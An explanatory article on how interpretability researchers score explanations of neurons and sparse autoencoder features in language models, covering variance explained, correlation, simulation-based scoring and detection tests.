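# How researchers measure whether a neuron's function has been explained

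## What a neuron is and what an explanation of it claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters so that the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside such networks, and one of their long-running projects is to explain neurons one at a time. For example, one neuron might respond to dogs, another might respond to a letter of the alphabet, and a third might raise the probability that the next word is a year. An explanation here is a short account, in words or as a formula, from which someone could predict the neuron's behaviour.

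Such an account is easy to write but harder to check, and there are far too many neurons for people to check one by one. GPT2-medium, a small language model by present standards, has 98,304 of them (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). At five minutes per neuron, one person working full time would need about four years. Programs can write explanations much faster. The method in *Neuron to Graph* (2023) produced an explanation for every neuron in a model in about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. Nobody is going to read them all, so researchers need a numerical score to decide which explanations to believe.

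### A neuron as a function

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) that every layer updates in turn. A neuron in one of these layers receives the current vector, x, in rescaled form. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

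a(x) = σ(u · x + b)

Here u is the neuron's list of input weights, which determine which inputs activate it, and the single number a(x) is its activation. In GPT-2, σ is a curve that stays near zero when the sum is well below zero and roughly equals the sum when the sum is large and positive. The neuron also has a list of output weights, v, which determine what it contributes when active. It adds a(x) · v to the vector that later layers receive.

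*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the neurons in newer model families such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Each neuron uses two lists of input weights to compute two sums, passes one sum through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. A strong activation can then be either positive or negative, so the same neuron adds v to the vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. An explanation based only on the largest positive activations can miss the contexts where the neuron subtracts v.

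The blog post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* examines how GPT-2 Large knows when to write "an" rather than "a", given that it produces one token at a time and has not yet produced the noun. When a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree was followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model predicted " an" with a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicted " a". The researchers then reran the lemon prompt but replaced the activation of one neuron, number 892 in layer 31, with its value from the apple prompt. This restored half of the gap between the model's scores for " an" and " a". This may be because the neuron's output weights line up with the model's internal vector for " an" far better than with the vectors for almost all other tokens. When the neuron is active, it more or less adds " an" to the prediction.

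### The input side and the output side

That is a good account of what the neuron does to the output, but it explains very little about what makes the neuron active. The neuron is most active just before " an", but this doesn't explain how the earlier layers predict that a word like "apple" is coming. The researchers looked briefly at where the neuron's input comes from, found no single layer that stood out, and wrote that they still had no full answer to their original question.

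An explanation can make claims about two functions, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. The input-side function maps an input to the neuron's activation. The output-side function maps that activation to the network's output, while the other neurons in the layer keep their values. Most published explanations concern the input side.

Researchers can also know what activates a neuron without knowing how it affects the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. This is a very clear description of what activates the neuron, but nobody could infer from it what the neuron contributes to the prediction.

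Guessing one side from the other is risky. In the last layers of GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that lower the probability of a particular group of tokens, such as years. These neurons are active far more often when the next token really is a member of the group. Someone who saw only the texts that activate such a neuron would call it a year neuron and would probably assume that it promotes years, which is the opposite of its effect. (Their guess is that these neurons temper the prediction when a year is plausible but not certain.)

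In other cases the two sides differ but fit together. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a unit that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition and that promotes the concept of war. Together, the two sides point to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The paper also compares input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 units that had passed tests on both sides. The descriptions were similar for 41 units and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one description added to the other or was a more general version of it.

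Output weights can also be harder to interpret than those of the " an" neuron. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports that in a model with GPT-2's design, a neuron's output weights alone can only narrow down what it promotes to about a seventh of the vocabulary, because its actual contribution depends about as much on when it is active as on these weights. Oskin therefore asks for one name for when the neuron is active and another for what it promotes, and for each to be checked against the model's behaviour, even if the list of words behind it looks sensible.

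### The forms an explanation can take

The simplest form of explanation is a concept label. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) calls Network Dissection arguably the most prominent method of this type. The method starts from a fixed set of concepts, each with example images, and looks for the concept that best matches where a neuron is active. Later work allowed logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These fit better, but they still can't include a concept that is missing from the original set.

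An explanation written as a sentence can be worded in any way. In the usual procedure, a language model sees some of the texts on which a neuron was most active and writes a description such as "References to political events and milestones." Because the wording is unrestricted, a person or another model has to interpret the sentence before it can be used to make any prediction.

Labels and sentences mostly describe a neuron as on or off, although its activation varies in strength. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, explain a neuron with a weighted list of concepts instead. One of their explanations of a neuron in an image classifier begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the neuron's activation on a new image, they estimate the probability that each concept is present, multiply each probability by the concept's weight, and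 add the results.

Where the inputs have a known structure, an explanation can be an exact rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and describes its neurons with rules of the form "this square is blank AND that one is theirs AND that one is mine". It also cites a neuron from earlier work whose rule covers both input and output: if a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

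Finally, an explanation can be executable. *N2G* (2023) represents a neuron as a branching graph of tokens, which can process new text and predict the tokens on which the neuron will be strongly active. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark of functions with known definitions, accepts explanations written as code and scores the code by how accurately it reproduces the function.

### Comparing activations with predictions

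Although these forms differ, most input-side scores come from the same procedure. Researchers choose a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, and record the neuron's activation on each one. They then use the explanation, without looking at the neuron, to make a prediction for each input. A formula compares the predictions with the recorded activations and returns the score.

For the comma neuron and the short text "Well, she paid, then left", the lists might look like this (the numbers are invented):

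| Token | Well | , | she | paid | , | then | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Prediction from "previous token contains a comma" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies fit this scheme, though their methods vary. In one, paid raters look at pictures and judge whether a concept is present. In another, the second list comes from existing labels for every pixel. In a third, a language model serves as a simulator, estimating the activations from the explanation. The studies also differ in what counts as one input (a whole image, a pixel, a token), in the probing dataset and in the formula. Some formulas measure how much of the variation in the real activations the predictions reproduce (R²), while others count hits and misses after sorting activations into "active"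 and "inactive" (precision and recall). The same explanation can score well on one formula and badly on another.

The scheme does not cover a neuron's effect on the model's output, because two lists of this kind contain no information about how the output would change if the activation were different. Finding that out usually means changing the activation and observing the output.

Whatever the scoring formula, researchers must test an explanation on inputs that were not used to write it. A program that stored a neuron's activation at every position in ten texts would predict those activations perfectly, but it could not predict the activations on an eleventh text. A written description can have a milder form of this problem if it includes something that the sample texts happen to share. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used 70% of their images to fit the weights, 10% for validation and 20% for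 the final score. *Neuron to Graph* likewise builds each graph from one set of texts and tests it on another. Its baselines include a simple lookup table, so readers can see how much the graph adds beyond memorization.

### Fidelity, completeness and simplicity

People want three things from an explanation of a neuron, and a single score can fail to distinguish them. Fidelity is how closely the behaviour the explanation predicts matches the neuron's real behaviour. Completeness is how much of the neuron's behaviour or role the explanation covers. Simplicity is whether the explanation is short enough for a person to use.

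A neuron's highest activations can occur on different kinds of images from its lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng found an example in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The neuron's highest activations occur on pictures of snow and skiing, and its lower ones on pictures of dog-like animals.

- "Snow and skiing" is simple and correct about the strongest activations, but incomplete, since the dogs are missing.
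- "Snow, or any animal" is simple and covers both roles, but it has poor fidelity: it predicts activity for a goldfish.
- The weights of the neuron and of every layer before it reproduce each activation exactly, but nobody can take them in.

Completeness also extends across the two sides. A perfect account of when a neuron is active still leaves out its effect on the output.

A longer explanation can usually fit a neuron better, so researchers have to decide how long an explanation may be. Oikarinen and Weng's method adds concepts one at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if the next concept improves the fit too little. Singh and colleagues limit their rules to four successive yes-or-no questions about the board. They point out that a rule may fit a neuron badly just because the neuron depends on five conditions at once. A low score can therefore result from the length limit as much as from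 any disorder in the neuron.

### When roles and neurons do not match one to one

The ResNet-50 neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Any single label for such a neuron will be incomplete.

A concept can also be spread across many neurons, so that their joint activity represents it and no single neuron does. This is called a distributed representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding in brains. Researchers recording from the prefrontal cortex left out every neuron that individually tracked the details of a task, and could still decode those details from the remaining neurons together. Even in the case of the " an" neuron, a few other neurons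 in GPT-2 Large have output weights that point fairly strongly towards the same token.

Both problems have led many researchers to look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Each component is called an SAE feature. Most features don't closely match any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studied a random sample of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that, for 82% of them, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3. The features were also easier to interpret on average than randomly chosen neurons. Hu and colleagues note, however, that the same activity can be broken down into features in more than one way. Like a neuron, an SAE feature produces one number for each input, so researchers can score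 explanations of both with the same formulas.

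## Variance explained by a simple approximation

Once researchers have a neuron's real activations and the activations that an explanation predicts, they need to measure how close the two lists are. A common starting point is variance explained, written R². It compares the errors of the explanation with the errors of someone who knows nothing about the inputs and always guesses the neuron's average activation:

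R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

Here aᵢ is the real activation on input i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā is the average of the real activations. The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Predictions worse than always guessing the average give a negative R², with no lower limit.

In the previous section's invented example, the comma neuron's activations were about 3 on the two tokens that followed a comma and close to 0 on the other five, while the explanation predicted 1 and 0. The squared errors add up to 8.96 and the activations' squared distances from their average add up to 13.14, so R² is only 0.32. The score is poor even though the explanation picked out exactly the right tokens, because it predicted 1 where the activation was about 3. Predicting the average activation of each group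 instead, 3.1 and 0.08, raises R² to 0.99.

### How R² relates to correlation

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, regardless of their units. For the comma neuron it is 0.996 with either set of predictions. The two measures are connected by a formula, in which s stands for the standard deviation of each list and p̄ for the average prediction:

R² = r² − (s_p/s_a − r)² − ((p̄ − ā)/s_a)²

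Both subtracted terms are squares, so R² can never be higher than r². The first is zero when the predictions have the right spread, and the second is zero when they have the right average. Multiplying every prediction by one well-chosen constant and adding another makes both terms zero, so r² is the R² that the predictions would get after the best linear rescaling.

A correlation therefore sounds more impressive than the share of variance explained. An explanation with r = 0.8 accounts for at most 64% of the variance, and one with r = 0.3 for at most 9%. Either may account for much less if its predictions aren't rescaled. If the comma explanation had predicted 10 instead of 1, r would still be 0.996, but R² would be −6.3.

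Badly scaled predictions also occur in practice. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, note that SAEs trained with one common penalty tend to underestimate how active their features are, which makes the reconstructed activations too small. They measure this bias with a separate scaling factor, which equals 1 when there is no bias.

The fairer measure depends on what the explanation is meant to predict. "Active after a comma" doesn't specify whether the activation is 1 or 3, so it makes sense to allow rescaling. A formula meant to reproduce the activations should also get their size right. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so an explanation that is exactly backwards gets the same r² as a correct one. Researchers need to check the direction separately.

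### Scoring a yes-or-no explanation

Many explanations simply divide inputs into those on which the neuron should be active and those on which it should not. Gurnee and colleagues scored such explanations by splitting a neuron's activations into these two groups and measuring how much the variance fell:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) · σ²(v | y = 0) + β · σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

In this formula, v is the list of activations, y is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), β is the share of tokens labeled 1, and σ² is the variance. The part in square brackets is the average variance within the two groups. The score is about 0 if the label is unrelated to the neuron, because the groups then vary as much as the whole list, and it is 1 if all the activations within each group are identical.

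This score is the squared correlation between the activations and the label. To see why, let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations in the two groups. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, which is β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀)². The score is therefore

β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀)² / σ²(v)

The covariance of v and y is β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀), and the variance of y is β(1 − β). Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variances of v and y gives the squared correlation, which simplifies to the same expression. The score therefore includes the best rescaling, and the comma explanation gets 0.99 rather than 0.32.

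Gurnee and colleagues applied the score to neurons they expected to have clear roles. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons whose activations closely matched those of some neuron in each of the other models. They called a neuron "universal" if its average best correlation with neurons in the other models was more than 0.5 above a baseline, which used random mixtures of the other model's neurons. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons were universal. Such neurons also seem to matter for the model's predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Small, setting all the universal neurons (about 5% of the total) to zero changed the predictions far more than setting all the others to zero.

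After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which assigns a yes-or-no label to every token. Some labels come from the vocabulary, such as whether a token is in capitals or contains a digit. Others come from spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. The tests and some related searches turned up several families of neurons:

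- Unigram neurons, the most common type, are active on one particular word or part of a word. They mostly occur in the first two layers, often with several near-duplicates.
- Alphabet neurons are most active on the token for a single letter, and less so on tokens that begin with it. The researchers found them for 18 of the 26 English letters.
- Previous-token neurons, such as the comma neuron, depend on the token before the current one. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
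- Syntax neurons track grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network.
- Semantic neurons respond to a topic or context. Examples include neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text a token is, whatever the token may be.

These results depend heavily on the list of labels. After the researchers came across one previous-token neuron, they reran their unigram tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more. A neuron that scores badly on every test may have a role that nobody thought to include. Topics are a particular problem because they are hard to label automatically. The researchers relied on the source of each text and on topics they had named by hand, and they acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

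The researchers needed a different measure for position neurons, because position is not a yes-or-no property and a neuron's activity can rise and fall several times over a text. They computed mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position narrows down the activation, whatever the shape of the relationship.

### Why rare concepts get low scores

A label can identify a neuron's role almost perfectly and still explain less than half of the variance. Suppose that a concept is present on 1% of tokens. On those tokens, a neuron's activations have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. On all other tokens, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. Assume that both groups follow a normal distribution. The score then works out as follows:

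- Variance within the groups: 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.2575
- Variance between the groups: 0.01 × 0.99 × 5² = 0.2475
- R² = 0.2475 / (0.2475 + 0.2575) ≈ 0.49

A threshold of 2.5 on the neuron's activation detects the concept with almost no errors. In a million tokens, the concept is present on 10,000, and the activation falls below the threshold on only about 62 of these. Among the other 990,000 tokens, it rises above the threshold on fewer than one on average.

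The score is low because tokens without the concept are so numerous. Their activations vary only slightly, but they make up 99% of the data and contribute about 96% of the unexplained variance. If the concept becomes more common and nothing else changes, the same label gets a much better score:

| Share of tokens with the concept | R² |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 |

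A low R² is therefore weak evidence against an explanation that involves a rare concept, and most concepts in ordinary text are rare. A researcher who kept only labels above a fixed R² would tend to keep those for common things like punctuation and discard equally accurate ones for rarer things like a particular disease. Measures that count hits and misses, such as F1, would give the label in this example a nearly perfect score.

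The low score still describes the variance correctly, since half of the neuron's variation occurs within the two groups. A neuron affects later layers in proportion to its activation, so the small fluctuations may have some influence on the output. R² cannot show which fluctuations matter.

### Approximating neurons in a network that adds

Yes-or-no labels are less suitable for neurons whose activations vary smoothly, so researchers can try to find a formula for those activations instead. The best-known example is from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This is like telling the time on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one layer with 512 neurons. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can record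 each neuron's activation on every one. The network saw 30% of the sums during training and eventually learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

The researchers worked out that the network does this by placing numbers on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where the frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two numbers using identities from trigonometry, such as

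cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

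If this account is right, the activations of individual neurons should look like combinations of these sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues therefore approximated each neuron by a degree-2 polynomial at one of the five frequencies. The polynomial is a weighted sum of a constant, the four terms cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the products of any two of these terms. It has at most 15 coefficients to fit 12,769 activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the approximation explained more than 85% of the variance.

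This number doesn't measure whether the unexplained part matters to the network. To test that, the researchers replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values of their polynomials and left the other 79 neurons alone. The network's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) rose by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy did not change. A stricter replacement, which kept only the parts of each polynomial that correspond to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), reduced the loss by 77%. Some of the variation in these neurons, including some that the polynomials reproduced, apparently made the network slightly worse at its task.

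The output weights also fit this account. For example, the best polynomial for 44 of the neurons used k = 14, and these neurons affect the scores for the possible answers almost entirely through sines and cosines at that frequency.

Groups of neurons were easier to approximate than single ones. The network obtains cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) by taking weighted sums of all the neurons' activations. A single sine or cosine term explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each sum. When the researchers repeated this analysis on networks with other sizes and training set-ups, the average ranged from 65% to 99%. The average was lowest in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

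This case is unusually favourable for R² because the researchers could list every input and use their account of the algorithm to choose a formula. Even so, they report that the analysis took a lot of manual work. A more flexible formula would have fitted even more closely, but it would also have had drawbacks, and researchers studying modular addition have since asked how much such fits reveal about the computation.

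### Choices that change the score

Two researchers can get quite different R² values for the same neuron and explanation. One reason is that R² measures variation around the average activation, and it is easy to forget to subtract that average. With this mistake, always guessing the comma neuron's average activation would score 0.32 instead of the correct 0. The error is larger for neurons whose average activation is far from zero.

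Scores also differ depending on whether researchers fit and test the approximation on the same inputs. If they fit ten useless terms to 100 inputs, those terms will explain about 10% of the variance on those inputs by chance, and R² will probably be negative on new inputs. The risk is small when there are many more inputs than coefficients. Fifteen coefficients would explain only about 0.1% of the variance in random noise across 12,769 inputs, and Gurnee and colleagues' score needs only two averages. However, picking the best of several hundred labels also raises the winning score a little, so it is safer to check the chosen label on new text.

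The variance explained also depends on the type of text. SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained only on medical questions and answers explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs with the same capacity. An approximation that works well in one domain may be much less accurate in another.

R² also depends on whether researchers record the neuron's value before or after its nonlinear function. Suppose the values in the rare-concept example were recorded before this function, and the function replaces every negative value with zero. Half of the background fluctuations would disappear, and the same label's R² would rise from 0.49 to about 0.71. The change can be even larger for universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons' values before the function are usually well below zero and only occasionally very high, so the function flattens almost all of the background.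 Neither choice is wrong, but later layers receive the value after the function.

Outliers can affect R² the most, because it is based on squared distances. If one unrelated token among the million in the rare-concept example has an activation of 1,000, the label's R² falls from 0.49 to 0.16, although its predictions for the other 999,999 tokens are as good as before. An explanation that covered only that token would score 0.66. Researchers often leave out certain tokens for this reason. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, excluded padding, line breaks and the special token at the start of each text when they computed their correlations.

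### Variance explained for a whole layer

Researchers also use R² to judge how well an SAE reproduces all the activations in a layer at once. Each input then has a vector of activations instead of a single one, and there is more than one way to combine them. In a forum post, Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that people were using the term "explained variance" for different quantities:

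- The conventional definition adds up the squared errors over all inputs, adds up the squared distances from the average over all inputs, and then divides the first total by the second.
- Another definition, which the software packages SAELens and SAEBench use, divides the error by the distance separately for each input and then averages the results.
- A third computes R² separately for each dimension of the vector and then averages.

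The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose one input has a squared distance from the average of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 1. The conventional definition gives 1 − 11/101, or 89%. Averaging the values for each input (90% and 0%) gives 45%, because both inputs count equally. The input-by-input version would not work for a single neuron, because it would require dividing by almost zero whenever an activation was close to the average.

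Heimersheim tested whether a much simpler method could match SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The method sorts activation vectors into a few thousand clusters and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features could match. This comparison was misleading because the SAE scores came from software that used the input-by-input definition, while the clustering scores used the conventional one. Heimersheim learned of the difference from another researcher, Josh Engels, after posting the comparison. Heimersheim had also forgotten to subtract the average, and correcting this lowered one clustering score from 80% to 72%. In the corrected comparison, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, which is similar to basic SAEs but worse than better ones, which often exceed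 90%.

Within one layer, the two definitions were roughly proportional, so either is suitable for comparing SAEs as long as everyone uses the same one. If clustering the vectors alone can explain 80% of the variance, explaining 80% with an SAE does not show that its features describe the layer well.

Outliers are an even bigger problem for whole layers than for single neurons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which a few tokens produce extremely large values. In the middle layers of these models, a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. An SAE can get a very high score by reproducing this direction, even if it does a mediocre job on everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

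If the main direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. When w is 0.9, it is about ten times the reported value. Delisle and Tan found that this rule matched their measurements to within 0.2%.

Several methods reduce the problem, but not equally well in every model. Leaving out the first token of each text cut the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes, the distortion almost vanished for a set of published Qwen SAEs. They propose training the SAE on activations with the main direction removed, then adding that direction back to the SAE's output. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error on everything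 outside that direction by about a third. They studied layers, not individual neurons, but the same reasoning applies to any neuron with a few enormous activations.

### What neuroscientists can and cannot explain

Neuroscientists scored models of real neurons this way long before anyone applied the method to language models. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) argues that the ultimate test of understanding the early visual system is whether a model can predict a cell's response to any stimulus, including natural scenes. A standard model of a retinal cell takes a weighted sum of recent light levels and passes it through a fixed curve, much like an artificial neuron. For one cell, this model explained 81% of the variance in the response to a new sequence of randomly flickering light. However, the paper notes that the model's predictions would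 quickly get worse if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed, such as its contrast.

Predictions were less accurate further along the visual pathway. In one experiment, researchers showed ferrets 500 photographs and recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex. For the most predictable cell, a simple linear model reached a correlation of 0.73, which means it explained about 53% of the variance.

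Part of the remaining 47% may be impossible to explain. A brain cell responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and a model that predicts responses from the picture alone can't predict these differences. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* describes the usual remedy, which is to repeat the experiment and estimate how much of the response stays the same. This gives a "noise ceiling", the highest R² that any model could reach. In *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, researchers presented the same test stimuli 20 times. They used the response from each repetition to predict the average of the other 19, and took the average R² of these predictions as the ceiling. If the ceiling for a cell is 0.6, a model that reaches 0.53 has explained about 88% of the variance that any model could explain.

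An artificial network normally has no such ceiling, because the same input always produces the same activation. Any unexplained variance is therefore something the explanation has missed. The form of the explanation can still limit how much variance it explains. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution, even the best yes-or-no label can explain only 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. This limit is relevant to most of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied, because most were non-universal, and the values of such neurons before the nonlinear function are usually close to a normal distribution.

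## Predicting activations from a written explanation

An explanation written as a sentence, unlike a yes-or-no label or a trigonometric formula, needs a reader to turn it into predictions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They then used GPT-4 again to predict each neuron's activations from its explanation.

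### Explain, simulate and compare

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of text excerpts and keep the ones on which the neuron is most active.
2. The explainer (GPT-4) receives five of these excerpts and writes a short explanation. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up, each excerpt has 64 tokens, and each token comes with its activation. Negative activations become 0, and the rest become whole numbers up to 10.
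3. The simulator (also GPT-4) receives the explanation and some new excerpts without activations. For every token, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
4. The score is the correlation, r, between the predicted and real activations.

Take a neuron that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", and the short text "They won't stop the music now". Suppose that, for the token "stop", the simulator assigns a probability of 80% to 10 and 20% to 5. The prediction is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The full lists might look like this (the numbers are invented):

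| Token | They | won't | stop | the | music | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both lists have an average of 2. Subtracting 2 from every number, multiplying the two results for each token and adding up the products gives 60. The squared differences from the average add up to 62 for the real activations and 66 for the predictions. The score is the correlation, 60/√(62 × 66), or 0.94.

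Correlation suits this test better than R² because the simulator works on a scale from 0 to 10 and has no information about the neuron's real units. Bills and colleagues also used a test that needs more computation, in which they put the simulated activations back into the model and measured how much its output changed. They treated this test as the gold standard, but found correlation to be a reasonable substitute.

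### Top-and-random sampling

The score depends on which new excerpts the simulator receives. Most neurons are rarely active, so random excerpts often contain no active tokens. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 6% chance of including an active token. When every real activation is zero, the correlation is undefined.

Bills and colleagues therefore mixed the excerpts on which the neuron was most active with random ones, which is called top-and-random sampling. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give a second reason for sampling this way. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation for all its activity, but researchers can still test whether the explanation method works on the neuron's strongest examples.

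The random excerpts are there to penalize explanations that are too broad. Suppose the explainer had written only "the word 'stop'", and the simulator therefore predicted 9 for every "stop" and 0 for everything else. The scores would depend on which second text joined the test:

| Texts in the test | "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | "the word 'stop'" |
|---|---|---|
| "They won't stop the music now" | 0.94 | 0.97 |
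| The same, plus six tokens without "stop" | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The same, plus "The bus stop is over there" | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The mistake shows only in the text about the bus stop, and few random texts contain the word "stop" at all. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses a real unit of this kind to show that an explanation can be far too broad and still get a high correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the OpenAI explanations and found high error rates even among those given with the most confidence.

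### What OpenAI found in GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored badly. The average score was about 0.15, which corresponds to explaining about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations at best. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI adds that most of these well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones.

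Scores were lower for neurons in later layers. They also fell steeply for neurons in larger models, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose only slowly with better explainers, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those people wrote. Prompting GPT-4 to think of counterexamples, then revising the explanation using the neuron's activations on them, also raised scores.

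Bills and colleagues compared the explanations with a simple lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary. The table ignores context, so it predicts a neuron well only if the neuron responds to particular tokens wherever they occur. A written explanation that predicts no better than the table probably adds nothing about context. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, also used the comparison to find unusual neurons whose behaviour the table could not account for, including some that respond to similes.

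The team also tried changing the unit to fit the explanation. They started with a random weighted combination of the neurons in layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it. They then adjusted the weights to bring the combination's activations closer to the simulator's predictions, and repeated both steps. The resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Some of this gain is expected because the procedure directly optimizes the score, but the result still suggests that many of the low scores were due to the choice of neurons as units, and not just to poor explanations or a poor simulator.

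### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced tests that take less compute and replace these predictions with yes-or-no questions. They designed the tests for SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all tokens. They argue that knowing when such a feature is active matters more than knowing exactly how active it is.

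In detection, a language model (the scorer) reads the explanation and five short passages, then answers 1 for each passage it predicts will activate the unit and 0 for the others. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages and 100 non-activating ones for each unit. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the unit's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives about 0.5.

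Fuzzing tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are correct. In the example above, a mark on "stop" would be correct and a mark on "music" would be wrong. EleutherAI's early version used 70 activating passages per unit, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens.

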